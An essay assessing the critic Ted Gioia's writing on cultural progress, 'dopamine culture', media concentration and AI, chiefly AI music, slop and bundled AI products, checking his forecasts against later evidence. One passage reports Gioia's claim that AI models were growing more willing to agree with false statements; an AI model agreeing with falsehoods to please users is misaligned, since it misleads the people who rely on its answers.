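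In his other hypotheses, Gioia argues that technocrats, politicians and economists control the discussion of progress and are the wrong people to choose how it is measured. He expects more wisdom from the humanities, philosophy and religion, and believes that a society that destroys them is less likely to make real advances. He also expects music, books, family and friends to matter more to the quality of life than gadgets. He predicts that meaningful progress over the next ten years will come mainly from private lives and small communities.

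The definition is reasonable, and most economists would agree that income is only a means. Much of the rest depends on Gioia's claim about the last decade, which he asserts more than he shows. He calls the chart "illustrative" in its caption, so the date of 2015 is a guess. The Covid vaccines of 2020 were new technology, and they saved millions of lives. His claim would be easier to defend if he limited it to phones and social media, which he wrote about the following month.

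### Dopamine culture

Gioia had begun writing about the subject in March 2023, when he asked what happens to a culture built on intermittent reinforcement, the unpredictable rewards that psychologists used to shape the behavior of rats. According to the summary in *Scroll-and-swipe doom* (2023), he thought everything would get faster, shorter and dumber, and gave the two-minute pop song as an example. He published "The State of the Culture, 2024" on February 18, 2024, and it is first on his list of his most popular posts.

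The essay describes a food chain in which entertainment swallows art and distraction swallows entertainment. *The Junkification of American Life* (Brooks, 2024), a New York Times column that took up the idea, explains that art makes demands on people while entertainment gives them what they want. Commercial pressure favors entertainment, so superhero films have been displacing serious drama. TikTok and Instagram, which offer distraction, are now displacing entertainment. Gioia's evidence included layoffs in Hollywood and a drop in new scripted television series, though the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 had also stopped production for months.

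Distraction differs from entertainment in that each stimulus lasts a few seconds and then has to be repeated, Gioia writes in a passage quoted in White Hutchinson's *The dystopian future of entertainment*. He expected the distraction business to become larger than arts and entertainment combined. The repetition feeds a loop in which the brain releases dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and the user wants more. In a passage reprinted in Thompson's *The Rise of Dopamine Culture* (2024), Gioia argues that past a certain point addicts keep going mostly to avoid the pain of stopping. The process ends in anhedonia, the inability to enjoy things.

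Gioia thinks the platforms want this. *From art to entertainment to distraction to addiction* (Carrigan, 2024) quotes his claim that the platforms are all moving to endless scrolling, and that their algorithms punish outside links because a link might let the user escape. He expected virtual reality headsets to make matters worse.

The essay's chart has three columns, for slow traditional culture, fast modern culture and dopamine culture. The row on sport moves from playing to watching to gambling. Gioia told Anstruther that the chart reached millions of people, and that no magazine would have let him illustrate his own article. The marketing writer Seth Godin reprinted the chart in *The defensive arrogance of TL;DR* (2024) and credited Gioia with the term.

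Several critics who shared Gioia's worry disliked his explanation. Two days after the essay appeared, the game designer Adrian Hon objected in *Dopamine for Me, Addiction for Thee* (2024) that dopamine is not a pleasure chemical and has many functions in the brain, including helping people learn and pursue goals. Hon thinks people say "dopamine" when they mean "addiction" because it sounds scientific and kinder. He noted that Natascha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design*, a 2012 book about how companies build slot machines to create addicts, never mentions dopamine.

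Wisdom of Crowds' *Love is not Dopamine. Happiness is not Dopamine* warned that this way of talking could even help the companies, because if love, poetry and pizza are all just dopamine, an app that supplies dopamine is doing nothing unusual.

L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and ethics, cites the 17th-century thinker Blaise Pascal in a passage quoted by Belshaw in *The art of distraction*. Pascal thought people seek diversion because silence makes them think about death and the vanity of what they do, and that even a king needs courtiers to keep him from thinking about himself. "We are all of us kings now", Sacasas writes, surrounded by devices that do the courtiers' job.

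Gioia could accept Hon's correction with very little damage to his argument, because Hon agrees that designers build compulsion loops on purpose, and most of the essay still works with "addiction" in place of "dopamine". Sacasas raises a harder problem. If people have always fled from their own thoughts, the platforms are meeting a demand they did not create, though they may have made it much worse. The weakest step in Gioia's argument is from scrolling to anhedonia. He supports it by quoting Len Lantz, but Lantz is describing patients with major depression who can't understand why they feel so bad, and he does not mention phones in the quoted passage.

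A week later, in *13 Observations on Ritual* (2024), Gioia responded to readers who had asked what they should do, but he did not address the dispute over brain chemistry. He passed on a comment from a teacher, Adam Whybray, whose students often said they couldn't concentrate on a film. One had begged to look at his phone instead. This is only one teacher's experience, but it bears more directly on the essay's claim than the passage on depression does.

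Gioia proposed ritual as a remedy. He spends his mornings on breakfast, printed books and music, and tries to stay offline until after noon. A ritual is repetitive, like scrolling, but it happens in a particular place and ends. This advice suits Sacasas's diagnosis better than Gioia's own, since following it means getting used to the quiet that Pascal said people run away from.

### Fifty people

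Gioia's essays on songs, search and scrolling reflect his view that too few people control the culture. He told Henderson that four studios make most films, four streaming services bring most of them into the home, three companies control most hit songs and five publishers account for 80 percent of books. Two companies, Alphabet and Meta, take 60 percent of online advertising money. He concluded that about 50 people now control the culture, and compared this with Tom Wolfe's claim a generation earlier that 3,000 people ran the art world.

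Those percentages are Gioia's own, and the comparison is loose. Wolfe was counting the people who decided which painters were fashionable, while Gioia seems to be counting owners and top executives, who have always been fewer. He also said that a 1948 Supreme Court ruling had barred studios from owning distribution until very recently, but that case was about studios owning movie theaters, and they went on distributing their own films. Still, the concentration is real, and he may be right that it makes companies cautious.

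Gioia wants independent writers and musicians to build parallel institutions. He sees a counterculture on Substack, Bandcamp and YouTube, though he finds it curious that Alphabet owns YouTube. When he first met the people who run Substack, he urged them to give annual awards for independent writing and music, because the existing prizes all go to the big institutions. He has told Rick Beato, a music YouTuber with millions of followers, that Beato must become the next record label. Gioia thinks that in about five years, popular individuals will turn into businesses that can outlive them.

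Gioia admitted a bias in *In 2024, the Tension Between Macroculture and Microculture Will Turn into War*, and he has a stake in the outcome because he makes his living on the independent side. He has also taken up the habit he once disliked in other critics. He told Kornhaber to expect a rebirth, with a "new romanticism" that puts people before technology. He told Henderson that the phrase began as a joke and that the movement is in its very early days.

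Henderson asked how all this fits with working on Substack, which also has investors. Gioia agreed that the investors' interests may differ from those of writers and called his reliance on the company "a gamble I'm willing to take". He said that he keeps the rights to his work, and that Substack has built its reputation on supporting writers, who will leave if it mistreats them. Writers can take their mailing lists with them, though leaving is easier for someone with Gioia's readership than for a beginner who needs Substack to find readers. He also expects private equity firms to start buying newsletters. Owning the rights wouldn't prevent that, because the writers themselves would be selling.

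## Writing about AI, 2023 to 2026

Gioia used an AI program to compose a theme song for The Honest Broker before most people had heard of generative AI. This was probably in late 2021, since one reader's reply mentions the recent death of the jazz promoter George Wein, who died that September. Gioia joked that the tune would suit a rainy-day weather forecast if he ever became a meteorologist, and compared it to the Tin Man in *The Wizard of Oz* because it had no heart. A reader replied that the Wizard tells the Tin Man to judge a heart by how much other people love him, so AI music would have a heart in that sense if it became popular. Gioia has argued ever since that AI music won't catch on, at least among people who are paying attention.

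### Lawyers and dead musicians

He made his first long list of forecasts in *Twelve Brutal Truths about AI Music* on June 12, 2023. He began by noting that some experts expected AI to bring an age of growth and others expected it to wipe out the human race. He wrote that those questions were "definitely above my pay grade" and that he had "enough trouble worrying about music". He doesn't seem to have taken a position on extinction since then. His later complaints are mostly about bad art and companies that ignore what their customers want, and would still apply even if AI never became much more powerful.

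He has been more willing to take sides on regulation, at least where musicians' pay is involved. In *I Revisit My Doom-and-Gloom Forecasts*, published the day after the list came out, Gioia welcomed a demand from members of the European Parliament for more transparency and better pay in music streaming. He called it "a huge step ahead of anything happening in the US", where he thinks the big platforms have too much influence over legislators. The demand had some bearing on AI, because he suspected that some of the "fake artists" on streaming services were AI. But it is hard to tell from this whether he would support rules on how companies build or release AI models.

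Gioia's first brutal truth was that AI music might disappear. He argued that the software can only make new songs by learning from old ones, so a few court cases could destroy the whole business, but he added that nobody could count on this. His caution was wise, because lawsuits have changed who gets paid for AI music without ending it. According to The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, the song generators Suno and Udio have been settling lawsuits with record companies and music publishers and introducing new licensing arrangements, which artists may be invited to opt into.

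His second forecast was that AI would bring dead musicians back to life. He admitted that an AI John Lennon singing David Bowie looked like a gimmick, but he pointed out that the first jazz record was also a novelty, with horns imitating barnyard animals, and that he had wrongly dismissed "Rapper's Delight" in 1979. He expected the musicians' heirs to make it happen. In his experience, great musicians cared more about artistry than money, while their heirs often had "very different priorities" and would have superstars singing ringtones for the right price.

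A day later Gioia announced that this forecast had come true within hours, citing the news that Paul McCartney had used AI to finish a last Beatles song. A reader pointed out that the software had cleaned up an old recording of Lennon, which the other Beatles already had during their *Anthology* sessions in the 1990s, rather than generating his voice. The reader was right, and Gioia had declared the forecast fulfilled too early, although the same reader expected fully artificial Beatles songs "any day now".

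In the same post, Gioia recalled that as a management consultant he never met a colleague who wanted to measure how past advice had turned out. He said his own record was surprisingly good, "although a lot of it is dumb luck".

### Shrinking demand

Gioia made his least accurate forecast two months later, when he concluded from a summer drop in visits to ChatGPT that demand for AI was already shrinking. He wrote that companies had invested a huge amount but consumers were treating AI like the America Online startup disks that used to come in the mail (quoted in Bjarnason, 2023). In the subtitle of *Ugly Numbers from Microsoft and ChatGPT*, he wrote that AI was flourishing only in "shamming, spamming & scamming".

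Gioia argued that if AI really worked, visits to ChatGPT would be doubling every few weeks. A blogger replied in *Basing one’s whole argument on an irrelevant metric* that nobody should expect this of a service that had gone from zero to 100 million users in a few months. The arithmetic supports the blogger, since 100 million users doubling every three weeks would outnumber the world's population in less than five months. The blogger also blamed the school holidays for the dip in visits, as did some of Gioia's readers. One reader, a software engineer, said he used the paid version every day and would pay more for a better one. Another told Gioia to come back in a year or two, predicting that AI would not have collapsed.

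Gioia also wrote in the essay that AI was becoming more willing to agree with false statements. The research he apparently had in mind compared larger models with smaller ones and didn't track changes over time.

By December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), hundreds of millions of people were using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI. Gioia was therefore wrong about consumers, but he had a better case about business. The Economist estimated from a US Census Bureau survey in late 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at companies with more than 250 employees. It called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods and services in the past two weeks, which probably misses many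 employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. Still, three years after ChatGPT's release, 11% was well below what investors had hoped for.

### Cheap music

Gioia has a stronger argument about why AI music spreads. In an essay contrasting Hollywood with the music business, he wrote that AI tracks were turning up everywhere even though the genre had no devoted fans. They spread because a streaming platform can buy them outright, or make its own for almost nothing, and avoid paying royalties to real musicians. But listeners won't seek out inferior tracks, so the platform can only save this money if they aren't paying attention. In Gioia's view, this gives the platform a reason to keep listeners passive and indifferent.

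If Gioia is right, there should be a great deal of AI music and very little love for it. The first part is true. Bain & Company reports that the number of fully AI-made tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer rose from roughly 10,000 a day in January 2025 to more than 50,000 in November, or over 34% of all new uploads. These figures reflect how cheap the music is to make, but they don't show who listens to it. They also don't quite fit Gioia's mechanism, in which platforms save on royalties, because many of the uploads presumably come from people hoping to collect royalties.

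The second part is harder to judge, because AI music has had hits. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs, pictures and life story were AI-generated, had more than a million Spotify streams in a few weeks in 2025 before the public found out. In Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, Kristin Robinson describes hearing "A Million Colors" by Vinih Pray that June in TikTok clips of Kylie Jenner putting on makeup. She thought it sounded "kind of weird", and it turned out to be AI. By then it was near the top of TikTok's viral chart. Robinson sees the AI singer Xania Monet as the turning point.

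Gioia could reply that two of these hits prove his point, since the Velvet Sundown's listeners didn't know what they were hearing and the TikTok song was background music for a makeup video. But if the songs were played a million times before people learned they were AI-generated, they can't have been as "markedly inferior" as he says, at least for casual listening. Research described by Youbeat suggests that the label matters more than the sound, because people engage less deeply with music labeled as AI even when a human made it. This supports Gioia's claim that people don't want AI music, but not his claim that they can hear what is wrong with it.

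Aaron Ross Powell reached much the same conclusion as Gioia, but his argument doesn't depend on listeners noticing a defect. In *Who Is AI Music For?*, Powell (2026) tried Google's latest music model and found it "undeniably impressive". He thought you probably wouldn't notice in a coffee shop. But if you ask it for ska punk, you get generic ska punk, like the unnamed band at the party in a college movie, and never a song that could only be by Mustard Plug. So he predicts that few people will choose to listen to much AI music unless the models get far better at producing novelty, which he thinks may never happen. This argument is better than Gioia's because it explains how a competent song can still win no fans.

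Gioia wrote that AI was flourishing only in scams and spam, but it has other uses. Clayton (2026), in *AI-generated music rocks the music industry*, reported for Texas Public Radio that by November 2026 programs like Suno could make any kind of music imaginable from a simple prompt. That month Tobin Stone got into an Uber in Rome, and the driver played him an AI song about his ride to his hotel. Kirk (2026), in *AI Music Is Not Art*, felt something like awe, because the driver had probably made in a few minutes a complete song that would have taken human players weeks. Nobody lost a job over it, since nobody would have hired a band for one taxi ride. Stone was less impressed. In reply to a post that called it absurd for AI to be solving the hardest problems in mathematics while mainly supplying small businesses with bad graphic design, he called for the small business owners to be stopped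 "by any means necessary". Gioia has seen AI's low-quality uses very clearly, but his claim left no room for its work in mathematics.

### Booing in Austin

In March 2024 Gioia wrote about an audience that had booed a video praising AI at South by Southwest, the annual festival and conference in Austin. Pam (2024) reposted the opening of his account in *They Praised AI at SXSW*. According to Gioia, the booing began at the words "AI is a culture", got louder when someone used "disrupted" as praise, and was loudest at the claim that AI "fundamentally makes us more human". He called the event a debacle and a "reality check for the technocracy", and predicted that the public's antipathy to technology companies would "quickly escalate into hostility, maybe even rage".

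The video in that opening was a reel of conference panelists, less than a minute long, shown before a film at the premiere of *The Fall Guy*, Quartz reported. Readers might otherwise picture a technology audience booing its own leaders. According to a summary on Slashdot (2024), many people in the theater were probably writers and actors who had spent much of 2023 on strike, partly over AI. They had better reasons to boo than most people, so they are a poor sample of the public.

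The forecast has held up much better than the evidence for it. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, Krugman describes a backlash from the public and even major corporations. He blames AI companies for boasting, partly to impress Wall Street, that their technology would transform the economy, and for realizing only later how this sounded to everyone else. Fortune found a lot of anxiety even among people who use the tools. Gioia tends to treat dislike of AI as evidence that nobody wants it, but use has grown along with dislike.

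Gioia's essay also listed nine signs that people should be suspicious of technology leaders. Ryvar, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter who had loved neural networks since the 1990s and wanted them to succeed, agreed with all nine in the thread *“I actually think that AI fundamentally makes us more human.” (BOOOO)* (2024). Ryvar thought the audience was booing the people in charge of AI, not the technology. Much of what Gioia wrote the following year was also about those people.

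### Slop and force-feeding

In early 2025 he turned to slop, the common pejorative for low-quality AI-generated material made in bulk. *The New Aesthetics of Slop* (Gioia, 2025) set out to describe what happens when "vulgar technocrats control the arts". BoldBrush, a newsletter for artists, reprinted it that March and called its topic perhaps the most important one for creative people. In "The Ten Warning Signs" he argued more broadly that the whole "knowledge system" was collapsing.

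Gioia wrote about consumers again that summer in "The Force-Feeding of AI on an Unwilling Public". *Making Us Buy AI That We Don't Want* (2025), a Christian blogger's post on Patheos, summarizes the essay and adds the blogger's own complaint that Microsoft had put its AI assistant, Copilot, into Word and raised the subscription by $3 a month. Gioia started from a survey in which only 8% of people were willing to pay extra for AI. He asked whether any innovation that helped society had ever had so few willing customers. Everybody wanted electricity, radios, refrigerators and the internet, he wrote, and paid for them. He argued that because people don't want AI, companies have to bundle it with products they already need. Bundling also hides the losses, he added, since everyone pays and the company can pretend that everyone has embraced the technology.

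The 8% figure seems solid. Fortune (2026) reported the same percentage for a different question, whether people would pay monthly for AI without ads. But 40% chose a free version with ads, which weakens the comparison with radio. Americans bought radio sets, but advertisers paid for the programs, and few people today would pay a monthly fee for the search engine they use every day. People can want something a lot and still prefer not to pay for it. Also, 8% of American adults is about 20 million customers.

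Gioia's argument about bundling is stronger. If a company adds AI to a product and charges every subscriber for it, nobody can tell from the sales how many of them wanted it. This is also a good reason to distrust usage figures that count people who came across AI in software they already had. Bundling can't explain the use of ChatGPT, though, because people have to decide to open it.

In the essay, Gioia repeats "I don't get a choice" about customer service, search results, music on Spotify and books on Amazon. Some readers suggested ways to avoid AI, such as adding "-ai" to a Google search or switching to free office software. One objected that Gioia was conceding the fight by writing as if nobody had a choice. A university professor raised a harder problem, since the university's own software came with AI built in even if the professor forbade students to use AI in their essays.

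By September 2025 Gioia was much more cheerful. "We are winning the war against AI slop," he wrote in *Spotify Backs Down* (2025), a few days after Spotify announced stricter rules on impersonation and spam. He opened with a small example from Reddit, where a community's moderators had decided to allow AI images. The users hated the images and mocked the decision by posting slop of their own until they won.

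Gioia's claim that the war was going well was oddly timed, because AI uploads to Deezer were still climbing and would pass 50,000 a day within two months. Better evidence for his optimism came later. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* describes a proposal by music industry leaders to label songs made entirely or partly with AI, much as parental advisory stickers mark explicit lyrics. If the research on labels is right, this could considerably reduce the audience for AI music, but the proposal also suggests that the industry expects to keep selling it.

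That November Gioia wrote about McCartney again, crediting him with inventing "a new kind of protest song". McCartney had contributed a nearly silent track to an album protesting against AI companies' use of musicians' work. The protest is consistent with the Beatles record of 2023, since a musician can use software to clean up a friend's voice and still object to companies training AI on it without permission.

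### Being human, and Nat Adderley's three-handed bassist

In February 2026 Gioia declared the backlash against AI mainstream, citing a new *Toy Story* film in which, as he put it, toys lose their jobs to AI. He added that even tech companies were joining in. Three days later, in "The New Cool Thing: Being Human", he predicted that the new jobs would go to curators, concierges, caregivers, conversationalists and other "flesh-and-blood alternatives to bots" rather than to coders.

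The forecast makes some economic sense. If software makes one kind of work cheap, people may spend more on the kinds it can't do. It is too early to test this, and the jobs on the list differ a lot. A good concierge at an expensive hotel can earn a good living, but caregivers have been in demand for decades and most are still badly paid. Being hard to replace doesn't raise workers' wages if the people who need them can't afford to pay more.

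In March he asked whether Spotify was enabling "massive impersonation" of famous jazz musicians. His example was Nat Adderley, a Black cornetist and trumpeter who died in 2000 but now appeared as "a white guy playing with a three-handed bassist". Six months earlier Gioia had written that Spotify was backing down.

The case also bears on Gioia's 2023 forecast that dead musicians would come back. They did, but he had expected greedy heirs to arrange it, and an impersonator can do it without asking them. The new licensing deals may not help. The Trichordist points out that owning a recording does not give a label the right to the performer's identity, and that a copyright license doesn't cover that right either.

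In another essay, apparently from the spring of 2026, Gioia argued that artists would now have to work as a resistance movement, and that the only sustaining culture would come from the independent world. Several readers thought this had always been true. One, aged 75, had seen a lot of technology that was expected to destroy art but didn't. Another asked why AI should stay at the low end of culture when it had already produced superb moves in the board game Go. When a reader objected that small labels were still putting out exciting music, Gioia agreed and said he always adds that innovative music is "still out there—just harder to find".

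One listener replied that they had been enjoying bossa nova on Spotify while cooking dinner when a cover version made them suspicious. They looked up the artist and decided it was probably AI. After that, they went back to older albums because they could no longer trust a new name.
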